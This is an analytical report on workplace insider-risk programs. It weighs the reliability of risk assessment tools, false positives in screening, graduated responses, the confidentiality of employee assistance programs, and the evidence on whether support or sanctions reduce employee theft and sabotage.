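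Meloy and colleagues gave a one-day course on the WAVR-21 to 16 police officers, mental health professionals, HR staff and police analysts. Eleven of them then rated 12 real cases each.

| What they rated | Agreement, all 11 raters |
|---|---|
| Total number of risk factors present | 0.67 |
| Overall risk of workplace violence | 0.58 |
| Risk of serious physical harm | 0.57 |
| Domestic or partner violence | 0.91 |
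| Substance abuse | 0.81 |
| The workplace's own contribution | 0.24 |
| Protective factors | 0.23 |
| Losses, stressors and poor coping | 0.17 |
| Isolation | 0.15 |

The raters agreed fairly well on the overall level of concern, but much less on the reasons for it. Eight of the 21 items had poor agreement. This may be partly because the cases varied too little on those items to test them properly, and the files held little clinical detail. The five psychologists in the group did better overall, at 0.76 for the total, but they still agreed poorly on stressors and protective factors. This is a problem for a hub, because its plan depends on the reasons for concern. Two members could both rate Colin's case as medium, but one would want to talk to him because of the lost promotion, while the other would want to search his laptop because of the downloads.

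Tests of other tools show a similar pattern. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), trained researchers assessed 30 convicted terrorists in the Netherlands from long court files. Average agreement was good to excellent, but agreement on six indicators was low. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, 163 staff at youth facilities in Norway and Sweden rated three written cases. They agreed well on the overall level of risk, but agreement on single items ranged from poor to excellent. A company hub will rarely have files as complete as a court's, so its assessors will probably agree less than the Dutch researchers did.

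A hub can make its assessments more reliable with little extra effort by having two members rate a case separately before they discuss it. By a standard statistical formula, averaging two independent ratings would raise an agreement of 0.57 to about 0.73, and averaging three would raise it to about 0.80. The gain disappears if the raters hear the program manager's opinion first.

### The missing evidence on theft

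Assessors can agree and still be wrong, because they may share the same mistaken idea of what a dangerous person looks like. Checking their accuracy requires following people after the assessment to see who does harm. Meloy and colleagues cite research from clinical settings in which structured assessments predicted violence better than unstructured ones, and about as well as statistical formulas. But they had not yet tested whether the WAVR-21 itself predicts violence, and two of the three researchers earn money from its sale. Tests of prediction for workplace tools came later. Cawood, Scalora and Viñas-Racionero (2020) published an initial one for a different guide in *The Cawood Assessment Grid for Organizational (Workplace) Violence*.

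All of these tools concern violence. PERSEREC's white paper lists validated tools for six types of violence and none for stealing data. *Structured Professional Judgment Tools* (2022), a later PERSEREC reference guide for insider-risk staff, calls the approach the "current gold standard" in its summary, but it is also about assessing violence.

For theft and espionage, the closest equivalent is the scoring software built on the critical path. CREST reports that different users of the full version agree well, but that assessment comes from its developers. Liang, Biros and Luse (2016), in *An Empirical Validation of Malicious Insider Characteristics*, used text mining to look for shared characteristics in 133 real offenders, and noted that such research is rare because the data is unavailable. A company that suffers a theft has little reason to publish the case file. So a hub that assesses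 a possible data thief is using a method with some support in a different field. This is still better than guessing, mainly because a written list makes people ask about innocent explanations, but the hub shouldn't present a "high" or "medium" rating to executives as a measurement.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because serious incidents are so rare, a hub has to be careful how it responds to a flag from a company-wide screen. Suppose three of a company's 3,000 staff are heading toward serious harm, and its screening system catches 90 percent of such people and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Even with these generous assumptions, the system would flag about 30 people wrongly and two or three correctly.

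| | Heading toward harm | Not heading toward harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.7 | 30 | 32.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | 2,967 | 2,967.3 |
| Total | 3 | 2,997 | 3,000 |

The system is right about 2.7 of every 32.7 people it flags, or roughly 8 percent. A flagged employee is therefore probably innocent, though a manager who hears "90 percent accurate" might assume otherwise.

The result depends heavily on who is screened. Suppose the company instead screened only people whom colleagues had reported for specific conduct, and one in 50 of them was heading toward harm. Out of 1,000 people, the screen would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 10 of the others, so 65 percent of the people it flagged would be dangerous. This may be why CISA says that risk rubrics work best once a team has identified a person of concern and knows the person is moving toward a malicious act. It is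 also a practical reason to build a good reporting culture, because colleagues' specific reports greatly narrow the group before any software is used.

When the hub screens everyone, there are about 11 false alarms for each real case. A response is therefore worth making automatically only if its benefit in the real case is more than 11 times its harm in each false one. Asking a manager whether a download was part of someone's job easily meets this standard, but suspending someone usually doesn't. A sufficiently valuable secret could seem to justify suspending 30 innocent people, but the company could protect it almost as well by blocking large exports for a few days, which it can undo with an apology. The first response to a flag should normally be similarly easy to reverse.

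Concerns about violence are harder to handle. Meloy and colleagues consider missing a future killer the most serious mistake an assessor can make, and it cannot be undone. Yet they also report that most spoken threats at work serve to vent frustration, manipulate people or get attention. Large organizations that assess many such cases usually find that the person has no intention of killing anyone. CISA advises treating every threat as plausible and promptly investigating everyone who makes one. A company can follow this advice and still allow for the likelihood that the threat is empty if it acts quickly without punishing the person. It can keep someone out of the building on full pay the same afternoon, while it finds out whether "I could kill my boss" was a figure of speech.

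### The ladder of responses

The hub can choose among several responses, and the more severe ones are harder to reverse. The reasons and risks in this table are judgments, not findings from trials.

| Response | What justifies it | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A change in behavior, or a fact that needs explaining | Warns a real thief, who deletes the evidence |
| Help, such as counseling or leave | Signs of distress, whether or not there is any risk | Feels like punishment if the company makes it compulsory |
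| Changed duties | A conflict or workload that makes things worse | Looks like a demotion and adds to the grievance |
| Reduced access | Access the job doesn't require, or a specific sign of misuse | Stops honest work and shows colleagues who is under suspicion |
| Closer review of activity | A specific concern that ordinary logs can't settle | Exposes private matters that have nothing to do with the case |
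| Formal investigation | Evidence of a serious breach | Leaves an innocent person resentful after months of suspicion |
| Dismissal | Proven serious misconduct, with a chance to appeal | Gives an angry person a motive for revenge |
| Referral to police | A credible threat of violence, or evidence of a crime | Takes timing and publicity out of the company's hands |

A hub doesn't have to take every step in order. A threat with a gun goes straight to the police, while a missed deadline may need only a conversation. The hub can also combine several steps. In Colin's case, the company reduced his access, reviewed his downloads and then talked to him. The order mattered because if he had been copying drawings to a competitor, talking to him first would have given him time to wipe the laptop. And if the team had reviewed his email before asking his boss a simple question, it would have read a lot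 of his private correspondence needlessly.

Offering help is the easiest step to justify, but it shouldn't become a way of gathering evidence. For example, the hub shouldn't try to find out what Colin told a counselor.

Reduced access does less damage when it applies to a whole department, like the block on bulk copying. Restricting one person sometimes makes sense, but the restriction should have an end date. Without one, it tends to stay in place after people have forgotten the reason, and the organization keeps treating the employee as a suspect long after the case has closed.

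Managers often turn to dismissal too early because it looks like the most decisive way to protect the company. Dismissal ends the person's authorized access, but not their knowledge of the systems or their anger, and many of the computer saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study were former employees. The company also loses the chance to notice that an unhappy employee is getting worse and do something about it, as a manager who sees them every day might. Dismissal is plainly right for proven theft or violence, but it may turn someone who is merely difficult and has a high risk score into the kind of threat the program was supposed to prevent.

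Whatever response the hub chooses, it needs to reassess the case on the date it set. CISA recommends using the same rubric each time to see whether the person is moving toward harm and how fast. At Colin's two-month review, the team should check whether his grievance has ended and how he took the result, because a second disappointment could change the assessment. If nothing worrying has happened, the team should close the case and lift any remaining restriction that applies only to him.

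## Employee assistance and other forms of help

Marta gave Dev the number of the employee assistance program (EAP), a service that the company pays for but can't see what happens in. Help is one of the mildest responses a hub can offer, and an EAP is usually the first kind of help available because the company already has one. According to the payroll firm ADP (2026), 98 percent of mid-size and large companies have an EAP.

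### How an EAP works

Employers pay for employee assistance programs, which are free for employees to use. OPM's *Employee Wellness Programs (EWPs)* (2023), a guide from the US government's personnel office, gives a typical cost of $12 to $40 per employee a year. A pump manufacturer with 900 staff would pay between $10,800 and $36,000 a year. The service normally includes short-term counseling, financial and legal advice, help finding care for a child or parent, and referral for drug or alcohol problems.

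Dev would call a helpline, describe the problem and get a few sessions with a licensed counselor, up to a limit set in the employer's contract. Attridge and Pawlowski (2023), in *Formal Management Referrals Compared to Self-Referrals to Counseling*, examined 41,986 clients of one US provider and found that 54 percent had a limit of five sessions per problem. Many people need fewer. Clients in OMNI Institute's study of Colorado state employees, *Impact of Employee Assistance Services on Workplace Outcomes* (2024), averaged 2.77 sessions. Someone with severe depression needs longer treatment, which they or their health insurer must pay for.

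About 97 percent of the clients in Attridge and Pawlowski's data came on their own or because someone, such as a friend, informally suggested it, as Marta did to Dev. Employers formally referred the other 3 percent, typically over poor performance or substance abuse. In *Formal Referrals* (2022), ComPsych promises to tell HR whether a formally referred employee completed the sessions, but nothing about their content. The US government has a stricter rule in Federal Occupational Health's *Employee Assistance Program Statement of Understanding* (2023), a form that clients sign. Even after a formal referral, a supervisor learns nothing without the employee's written consent. The employee can ask for a note confirming attendance and decide whether to hand it over.

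Otherwise the employer sees only totals, such as how many people used the service. Even totals can expose someone on a small team. If the provider reported that one person in purchasing had asked about a parent's illness, Marta would know who it was. OMNI Institute withheld any count below 11 when it described its participants, and an EAP could do the same.

### The confidentiality boundary

The federal form allows a counselor to disclose what a client says in four situations: the client consents in writing, someone's life or safety is in serious danger, the law requires disclosure, or the counselor suspects abuse or neglect of a child or other vulnerable person. OPM also tells federal employees that anything suggesting a threat to national security must be reported to law enforcement.

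Theft of a private company's data isn't on either list, so a counselor who hears that a client plans to sell pump drawings may have to keep it confidential, depending on state law and professional rules. Sabotage is less clear, because OPM's web page says in one place that counselors must report threatened crimes that would cause substantial property damage, and in another mentions only crimes that would hurt someone. A company should ask its provider how it handles these cases and tell employees the answer before their first session.

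An employee facing discipline can benefit from letting the employee assistance program confirm that they are getting help. A supervisor may then postpone the penalty, though the U.S. Office of Personnel Management says this is up to the supervisor. The employee's consent should cover a single fact, such as attendance, and have an end date.

A fitness-for-duty examination differs from counseling because the employer orders it, to find out whether someone can do the job safely, and receives the result. US law generally allows the examination only when the employer has objective grounds to think a medical condition is interfering with the work or making the person dangerous. Uprise Health (2022) lets employers arrange these examinations through the EAP, which is convenient but makes it easy to confuse the examiner with a counselor. A clinician other than the employee's counselor should do the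 examination and tell the employee at the start who will read the report. The employer needs to know whether the employee is fit for work and with what restrictions, but seldom needs to know the diagnosis.

Having counselors tell the hub about angry or desperate clients, as some security managers will still want, would rarely identify a dangerous employee. If 4 percent of the pump manufacturer's staff use the EAP each year, the hub would receive information about 36 people annually. At a rate of five dangerous employees in 10,000, it could expect one of them to be dangerous about once every 55 years. Even if EAP clients were ten times as likely as others to do serious harm, it would be once every five or six years. By then employees would have stopped calling the EAP, starting with those who had something to hide.

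Suspicion alone can do damage, because an employee deciding whether to call a helpline cannot check whether the allegations against it are true. In 2024 the BBC alleged that Health Assured, a large British provider, had let corporate clients listen to helpline calls without the callers' knowledge. The company's chief executive called the claims "categorically untrue" (Browne, 2024, *Health Assured denies report it breached confidentiality of callers*). The BBC later reported, in a headline quoted in Make Difference Media's *Those negative news stories*, that the provider's accreditation had been suspended.

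### How many people use an EAP, and does it help?

Few employees use an EAP in any given year. ADP puts the figure at 4 percent, and a 2013 survey of 82 providers, reported by SHRM, an association of HR professionals, found a median of about 3.5 percent. Low use isn't necessarily a failure, since most people don't need a counselor every year. But in a 2025 Prudential survey of 2,946 US employees, reported by WorldatWork, 55 percent had never tried their EAP, and 31 percent of those, or about one in six of all respondents, had needed help. The barriers included stigma and worries about confidentiality, according to ProgramBusiness' *Study Finds Stigma Prevents Many U.S. Workers From Using Mental Health Benefits*.

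Employee assistance providers report very large improvements. In Attridge and Pawlowski's data, formally referred employees missed an average of 12.2 hours of work a month before counseling and 0.3 hours afterward. But Pawlowski works for the provider, and the study had no comparison group. Managers tend to refer employees when their problems are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

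The better studies compare users with similar employees who didn't use the service. OMNI Institute did this twice in Colorado, matching people on depression, anxiety, absence, drinking and other characteristics. *Impact of Employee Assistance Services on Depression, Anxiety, and Risky Alcohol Use* (Richmond, Pampel and colleagues, 2016) reported some of the first study's results. *The Effects of an Employee Assistance Program on Productivity at Work* (Zieringer and Zapf, 2024) used a similar design.

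| Study | Users / non-users | Distress | Work performance | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, begun 2013 | 156 / 188 | Depression and anxiety fell more among users; risky drinking didn't | Users' concentration improved more | Users lost 4.8–6.5% fewer hours a month to illness |
| Colorado, begun 2023 | 141 / 141 | Depression and anxiety fell more among users; distress about work didn't | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
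| Zieringer and Zapf | 73 / 134 | No significant difference in heart-rate measures | Users improved more at four weeks and six months | No change at six months |

EAP counseling probably makes people feel somewhat better. In the second Colorado study, users' anxiety and depression fell by nearly 0.3 standard deviations more than non-users', a modest gain from about three sessions. The evidence on its effects at work is mixed. The second study may have missed a real benefit, because 38 percent of the non-users were getting professional help elsewhere, compared with 22 percent in the first study. The second study also had no usable timecard data and measured absence and concentration with only one question each.

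Matching EAP users with non-users tends to overstate the benefits of EAPs. People often call when they are at a low point that will pass, while a non-user with the same depression score may feel that way all year. The caller would then recover more even without counseling. This is a reason to distrust the savings that vendors advertise and OPM's claim, taken from a 1990 Labor Department publication, that every dollar spent on an EAP saves $5 to $16.

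An EAP is worth having because it helps people, but no published study appears to have measured whether it reduces insider incidents. The nearest outcome is workplace injuries, and *A systematic review of the effectiveness of employer‐led interventions for drug misuse* covers two studies that examined them. One found that injuries fell after an employer introduced an EAP, but the reviewers rated the study's quality as low. The other had mixed results. Even an EAP that worked perfectly could prevent at most about 4 percent of a year's incidents if 4 percent of staff used it and they were no more dangerous than their colleagues.

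### Money, leave and a bad supervisor

In a 2025 analysis of more than 59,000 EAP cases, cited in CCA's *Workplace Well-Being Insights*, over half of the requests were for financial or legal help and only 4.1 percent involved traditional counseling. CCA sells EAPs, but the demand for financial help isn't surprising. Since counseling won't pay off a debt, an employer can also offer a small hardship loan, say $2,000 without interest, and recover it from wages over a year. HR or an outside credit union should run the scheme and keep the borrowers' names from the hub. Hub staff with that list would be tempted to treat borrowing as a warning sign, and employees with money trouble would go to a payday lender rather than ask their employer.

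Leave would help Dev more than counseling, since his problem is his father's stroke. Under US law, most employees who have worked for a year at a company with 50 or more staff can take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave to care for a seriously ill parent. But unpaid leave is little use to someone already short of money. Flexible hours may be enough for a person who mainly needs to be at the hospital by five.

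EAPs are also poorly suited to problems the workplace causes. Bouzikos, Afsharian and colleagues point out in *Contextualising the Effectiveness of an Employee Assistance Program Intervention on Psychological Health* (2022) that EAPs mostly treat the individual and leave the corporate climate alone. A counselor can help someone cope with a bullying supervisor but can't transfer either of them. Mediation, which federal EAPs should offer, suits two engineers who blame each other for a failed test. It is a poor choice when one person controls the other's pay or has made threats. In that case a transfer is better, provided the new job has the same pay and prospects. Otherwise the company has punished the person who complained. If three people have asked to leave the same team, the company should probably move the supervisor.

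Contractors often get none of this help. According to an old Q&A from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, its employee assistance program (EAP) is open to employees and their families, but contract staff get only limited emergency help. An insider-risk program that monitors contractors as it does employees should at least require the contractors' employer to provide an EAP.

### Help for people who are leaving

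CISA's advice on dismissals concerns access, equipment and escorts. An employer can follow all of it and still treat the dismissed employee decently. The manager can hold the meeting in private while IT ends the employee's access. HR can explain the final pay, health insurance and what a reference will say, and should give the employee the name and number of someone to call with later questions, such as a suspected error in the last paycheck.

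Access to the EAP can also continue after people leave. The Bureau of Prisons (2023) covers its staff for 18 months after they retire, and a company could, at little cost, buy six months' cover for people it lays off. Remaining employees will also notice how the company treats their former colleagues, which may affect perceived organizational support (their belief that the employer cares about them).

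### What security clearances show about stigma

People with security clearances have an unusually strong reason to hide a mental health problem, because losing the clearance can end a career. Official figures suggest that people seldom lose a clearance over their mental health. DCSA's *Fighting Mental Health Stigma* (2024) covers 7,707,459 cases, which the Defense Department dates to 2013 through 2023. The government denied or revoked a clearance in 142,336 of them. Only 178 of these decisions, or about one for every 43,000 cases covered, rested on psychological concerns alone. Another 1,165 involved psychological concerns along with other issues. According to DCSA, nobody lost a clearance solely for seeking care.

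The one-in-43,000 figure is too reassuring, though, because most of those people presumably had no psychological condition to report. DCSA doesn't say how many did. If one in 20 did, about one in 290 of those with a condition lost or failed to get a clearance for reasons that included their mental health. That is still a small risk, and some of the people affected had refused treatment they clearly needed.

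Yet many people still avoid care. DCSA acknowledges that cleared employees fear for their clearances, and cites a RAND study in which many service members didn't regularly seek care for their symptoms. Military Times (2023) reported that the fear had persisted despite years of assurances from military leaders. The problem has become more urgent at Fort Meade in Maryland, home of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. *5 suicides in 5 weeks* (Gellman, 2026) reports that five people who supported their work died by suicide there within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. It would be wrong to assume that fears about clearances contributed to the deaths.

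The fear has some basis. Cleared employees must report inpatient care, court-ordered care and certain diagnoses, and investigators may then ask for medical records or an independent evaluation. The official figures don't count the stress on employees who go through this and keep their clearance. OPM tells agency leaders to say that using counseling will "NOT necessarily" affect a clearance, which a nervous employee could easily read as a warning. A precise promise would be more convincing, for example that seeing an EAP counselor about grief doesn't in itself have to be reported.

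### Is this just surveillance by another name?

The clearance system also provides the best argument against letting a security program offer help. DCSA lists failing to seek needed treatment or follow recommended treatment among possible security concerns, so an employee can hardly regard treatment as voluntary once the security office knows about a condition. A private hub could easily create the same pressure. If it suggests counseling to Colin and records that he declined, his refusal may count against him at the next review.

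This objection is right about any service that reports to the hub, and reassuring language won't answer it. Separating the two does answer most of it. A company could adopt these rules:

- An outside provider runs the EAP under a contract that HR manages, and the contract bars it from giving the employer or the hub information about individuals except where the law or the client's written consent allows.
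- Managers tell everyone about the service, including people nobody is worried about.
- The hub can record that a manager offered help, but not whether the employee accepted.
- An independent auditor checks who can listen to calls or open files, and the company publishes the result to staff.

An outside provider will know less about the company than an in-house counselor, but OPM notes that employees may trust it more. Without naming anyone, the hub can still ask the provider how to approach a distressed person. The adviser should not be that person's counselor, who might accidentally disclose something confidential.

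A drawback of the separation is that a counselor may eventually hear about a planned theft and be unable to report it. But if counselors did report such plans, the client would probably say nothing. The company would still get no warning, and the counselor would have no chance to talk the client out of it.

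## Whether support or punishment reduces insider incidents

Employers can justify counseling and family leave as simple decency, but some people who run insider-risk programs argue that good management is also a defense, because employees who feel supported do less harm. Others put more trust in rules, monitoring and penalties. Both sides can cite research, but most of it concerns petty theft, wasted time or people's opinions, and very little concerns the serious incidents these programs exist to prevent.

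### Why an employee might hold back

Deterrence theory, which security researchers borrowed from criminology, assumes that people weigh what they could gain by breaking a rule against what they could lose. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, list three aspects of a punishment that factor into this decision: how severe it would be, how certain it is, and how quickly it would follow. The punishment can be formal, such as dismissal, or informal, such as losing the respect of colleagues.

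Suppose an engineer could sell a set of drawings for $50,000 and thinks getting caught would cost $200,000 in lost pay and legal trouble. If the engineer sees a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $20,000 and the theft looks profitable. At 30 percent, the expected loss is $60,000 and the theft no longer looks profitable. Tripling the punishment would change the calculation by the same amount, but a company can't make dismissal three times worse. It can often make detection more likely, and it has to tell employees when it does, because monitoring only deters people who know about it.

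*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) bases positive deterrence on reciprocity, the idea that employees repay good treatment by their employer with loyalty and bad treatment with misbehavior. The most important factor is perceived organizational support, which is employees' belief that their employer values them, treats them fairly and cares about their well-being.

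Past research suggests that this belief comes mainly from fairness, which has three parts. For Colin's lost promotion, the parts are whether the job went to the better candidate, whether the panel judged everyone by the same criteria, and whether anyone explained the decision to him respectfully. An employee who identifies with the company and shares its aims should protect its secrets even where no software monitors activity.

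The two theories differ most on employees who are already angry. Deterrence theory predicts that a credible threat of punishment will restrain them, while the theory behind positive deterrence suggests that they may take the threat as another insult.

### Three insiders, 23 organizations and a simulation

Moore's team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute made the best-known attempt to connect support with insider incidents. They first studied three disgruntled insiders who had deliberately harmed their organizations. They used public sources to rate each person from −2 to +2 on job engagement, connection with coworkers and perceived organizational support at early, middle and late stages of the incident.

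Perceived support was negative in all three cases. Engagement was negative in two and connection with coworkers in only one, so some of the insiders apparently still liked their colleagues. All three ratings tended to fall over time. But the team had picked cases that began with disgruntlement, so we would expect the insiders to feel unsupported.

In August 2016 the team surveyed insider-risk practitioners from an information-sharing group, one per organization. Each estimated how supported and fairly treated employees felt, and how often employees committed computer-related theft and sabotage. The team reworded two established questionnaires to ask about support and fairness, wrote its own questions about misbehavior, and had no resources to pilot the survey. Of the 25 replies, 23 had usable information on misbehavior. Only about five of those 23 people answered every question, so the team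 filled the gaps with statistically plausible values.

Organizations that scored one point higher on support scored 1.04 points lower on misbehavior (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). For fairness, the difference was 0.35 points (0.12 to 0.78). These figures are slopes, not correlations, so they can exceed 1. Moore and colleagues were a little surprised that fairness had the weaker relationship, and suggested that support across many areas matters more than fairness alone. But the two intervals overlap, so 23 organizations are too few to settle whether it does.

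More seriously, the same person supplied both estimates, and a security manager who is fed up with the company may believe both that it treats employees badly and that employees steal from it. The team recruited respondents through personal contacts instead of sampling at random, and warned that this made "generalizable inference" impossible. It also left open whether support causes better behavior.

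The last part of the study was a computer simulation of an organization with about 1,000 employees over 20 years. It moves people between groups according to these assumptions:

1. Of new employees, 90 percent start out satisfied with the organization.
2. Each month, 10 percent of satisfied employees become dissatisfied. Another 10 percent of the dissatisfied become satisfied again, except for a group, 5 percent of the workforce, that never does.
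3. Each month, 10 percent of dissatisfied employees become disgruntled. They can recover or leave.
4. Each year, 0.2 percent of disgruntled employees attack the organization.

The team chose these values partly to match two surveys. In one, about 55 percent of US federal employees were satisfied with their organization. In the other, Gallup classed 18 percent of workers as "actively disengaged", which the team treated as disgruntled. With them, the model has about 150 disgruntled employees at any time and produces six incidents in 20 years. If management halves the rate at which employees become dissatisfied and raises their recovery rate by half, incidents fall to three.

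The team built the assumption that satisfaction prevents incidents into the model, so the result can't be evidence for it. The result shows only how large the benefit would be if the assumption were true and the numbers were right. Moore and colleagues call their assumptions "arguable" and say the result is very sensitive to the share of disgruntled employees who attack. The model also leaves out contented employees who steal for money and any effect of monitoring or punishment.

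The team estimated that the same improvement would cut yearly costs by 25 percent. It assumed that a satisfied employee does something counterproductive once every two months and a dissatisfied one four times as often, at a cost of $500 each time, and that an insider incident costs $1 million. With 550 satisfied and 450 dissatisfied employees, the counterproductive behavior would cost about $7 million a year and insider incidents about $300,000. Nearly all the savings therefore come from ordinary productivity, which may be a good reason to manage people well but has little to do with insider risk.

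### What a careful explanation did to theft

Better evidence comes from three factories owned by one American company. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Jerald Greenberg (1990) describes how the company lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut everyone's pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of the plants. Pay stayed the same at the third plant, which didn't depend on the contracts.

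Greenberg randomly chose which of the two plants would get a proper explanation of the pay cut. At that plant, the company president spoke to the workers for about 90 minutes, showing charts of the company's cash flow. He said how much he regretted the decision and spent an hour answering questions. At the other plant, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes without apologizing, and offered to take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

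Headquarters staff measured theft each week as the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock they couldn't account for. They didn't know what Greenberg expected to find.

| Plant | Unexplained losses during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% | 12 |
| Pay cut, careful explanation | 5.7% | 1 |
| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 |

Losses were 5.2 percentage points higher at the plant with the brief announcement than at the plant with no pay cut, and 2.0 points higher at the plant with the careful one. The better explanation seems to have prevented about 60 percent of the extra theft. The plants had similar losses before the cut and after normal pay returned, so it is unlikely that one of them simply employed more thieves.

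The study compares one plant with another, and Greenberg acknowledges that an unknown difference between them could explain the result. The careful explanation also combined more information, more remorse and a more senior speaker, so nobody can say which of these worked. Stealing tools is also very different from stealing designs. But the study measured missing property instead of opinions, and the losses rose and fell with the pay cut. A company about to announce bad news can copy the method in an afternoon.

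Other research on pay also suggests that unfairness encourages dishonesty. In an experiment described in CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less*, people reported their own scores on a set of questions and received either 5 or 25 cents for each correct answer. When everyone knew both rates, those paid 5 cents cheated more often, although they gained less by it.

Fair procedures may also matter more than job satisfaction. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that people who thought the company's procedures were unfair reported seeing more theft. Job satisfaction and the fairness of pay didn't predict theft. This raises doubts about Carnegie Mellon's simulation, which relies entirely on satisfaction.

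### Monitoring can backfire

Monitoring may make employees behave worse, even though it should deter misconduct by making detection more certain. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies in which monitored employees broke more rules. They were more likely to cheat on a test, steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. The researchers argue that people under surveillance unconsciously feel less responsible for their own conduct because the company is already checking it.

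A survey alone couldn't show that monitoring causes misconduct, because companies may install monitoring where people already break rules. The researchers ran an experiment, which avoids that problem. They also found that monitoring did less damage when people felt fairly treated. Chase Thiel told BRINK News that the misconduct in this research ranged from theft and sabotage to lateness and slacking. The effect may well be real for cheating on a test but much smaller for a theft that could lead to prison.

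By contrast, theft fell significantly and productivity rose when five companies installed theft-monitoring software in 392 restaurants. The restaurants got the software at different times, so researchers could compare those that already had it with those still waiting. The improvements came mostly from staff changing how they worked, rather than from dishonest people leaving.

Both findings could be right. Software that checks for a particular kind of theft gives a waiter a specific reason to expect to get caught. A general warning that the company is watching gives him less reason to expect that and may cause just as much resentment. If so, an insider-risk program should monitor bulk copying of valuable files, not typing speed.

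### What the research on sanctions measured

There is much more research on punishing employees than on supporting them, but little of it observes what employees do. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, an appendix to a journal article, covers 53 studies of deterrence at work from 2000 to 2022, 49 of which relied entirely on self-reports. Many of the studies asked whether employees intended to follow a security policy, or what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Two of the 53 looked for side effects of controls, and one looked at whether the benefits lasted.

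Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that sanctions have some effect. Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) found that certainty of detection and severity of punishment both had medium-sized effects on security compliance, between 0.30 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Trang and Brendel also found an overall effect. It was stronger for malicious acts than for careless ones, presumably because people consider the risk before stealing something but not before holding a door open for a colleague. It was also stronger in countries where people accept hierarchy more readily or are less comfortable with uncertainty, so the same penalties may not work equally well in all of a multinational company's offices.

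Combining surveys doesn't remove the weaknesses they share. Trang and Brendel found no meaningful difference between studies that used imaginary situations and those that asked about real behavior, but the studies of real behavior usually relied on self-reports too.

Among the 53 studies, several found that the likelihood of getting caught influenced people while the harshness of the punishment didn't. Others found an effect for severity, or for neither. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between employees:

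- Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the expectation of punishment had more influence on employees with little commitment to their employer.
- Li and colleagues (2010) found that harsh sanctions made people with moderate or strong personal objections to internet misuse less willing to comply.
- Lowry and colleagues (2015) found that severity, certainty and speed had no significant influence on "reactive" computer abuse, meaning abuse in response to something the employer did.

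Many computer saboteurs wanted revenge, so the last finding suggests that threats may work least well on the angry insiders whom support is meant to help. However, the finding comes from a single survey, and few survey respondents have ever come close to sabotage.

The most useful of the 53 studies for a manager may be a field study by Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), which used company records. After an employer punished people for wasting time online, the punished employees and their colleagues changed their behavior, and the change lasted until the data ended three months later. The study had no control group, so something else could have caused the change, but it is some evidence that visible enforcement influences people who were not punished themselves.

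Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should directly examine deterrence theory's basic assumptions, which may not hold for every kind of security behavior. The theory assumes, for example, that employees know a rule exists. An analyst who has never heard that customer data mustn't go into a public chatbot can't weigh the penalty for putting it there.

### Two similar surveys with different lessons

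Questionnaires can do little to settle whether support or punishment reduces insider incidents, as two British surveys show. In *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations*, Safa, Maple and colleagues (2019) asked 444 employees about punishment and opportunity. In *The Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, Safa and Abroshan (2025) surveyed 482 employees using social bond theory, which holds that people with strong ties to a group are less likely to break its rules. Both studies estimated how strongly each factor was linked to favorable attitudes toward security.

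| Survey | Factor | Estimated link with attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Job satisfaction | 0.722 |
| 2025 | Security training | 0.716 |
| 2025 | Sense of obligation to the employer | 0.698 |
| 2025 | Job security | 0.658 |
| 2025 | Emotional commitment | 0.604 |
| 2025 | Perceived organizational support | 0.302, not significant |
| 2019 | Severity of sanctions | 0.789 |
| 2019 | Certainty of sanctions | 0.722 |
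| 2019 | Reducing provocations, such as stress and disputes | Not significant |

The 2025 survey doesn't refute the case for support, the factor positive deterrence depends on most, although its result looks unfavorable. Support only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.061 against 0.05. The survey also measured job satisfaction partly by asking whether the employer recognizes people's effort and appreciates good work, which most researchers would call organizational support. When a model includes two factors this similar, it can easily attribute the effect of both to one of them.

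Safa and Abroshan's survey provides little evidence that support or punishment reduces insider incidents. To measure insider threats, they asked employees whether they agreed with statements such as "I do not abuse my legitimate access to systems." An employee who steals data would agree too. The questions about attitudes asked whether protecting information is wise and valuable, and few employees are likely to say no.

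The 2019 survey has the same problem, because respondents had to judge for themselves whether reducing provocations would improve their own attitude to misbehavior. Neither this survey nor the later one observed any insider incidents. Someone who read only the 2019 survey might conclude that a company should punish people and ignore their frustrations, while someone who read only the later one might recommend job security and training.

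### Does bad behavior come first?

Theft may also make companies less supportive. Managers who keep discovering that laptops are missing might introduce bag searches, stop approving flexible hours and grow suspicious of staff. A survey taken at that point would show low support and high theft, even if the theft came first. Similarly, someone who has already decided to sell company secrets may come to think of the company as a bad employer, because that makes the decision easier to live with.

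A third factor could also cause both low support and theft. An incompetent manager may treat people unfairly and leave the stockroom unlocked. In that case, locking the stockroom would reduce theft without making anyone feel more supported.

Reverse causation is unlikely to explain Greenberg's results, because the company cut pay after losing contracts, not because workers were stealing. It is also unlikely to explain the results of the experiment with 5-cent and 25-cent payments, but it could explain those of Carnegie Mellon's survey. Together, the studies suggest that unfair treatment can cause some petty dishonesty, but the evidence that it causes anything more serious is mostly analogy.

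### Insiders who don't mind their employer

Support should reduce incidents most among people with a grievance. A considerate supervisor may make no difference to people who want money, believe in a cause or work for a foreign government.

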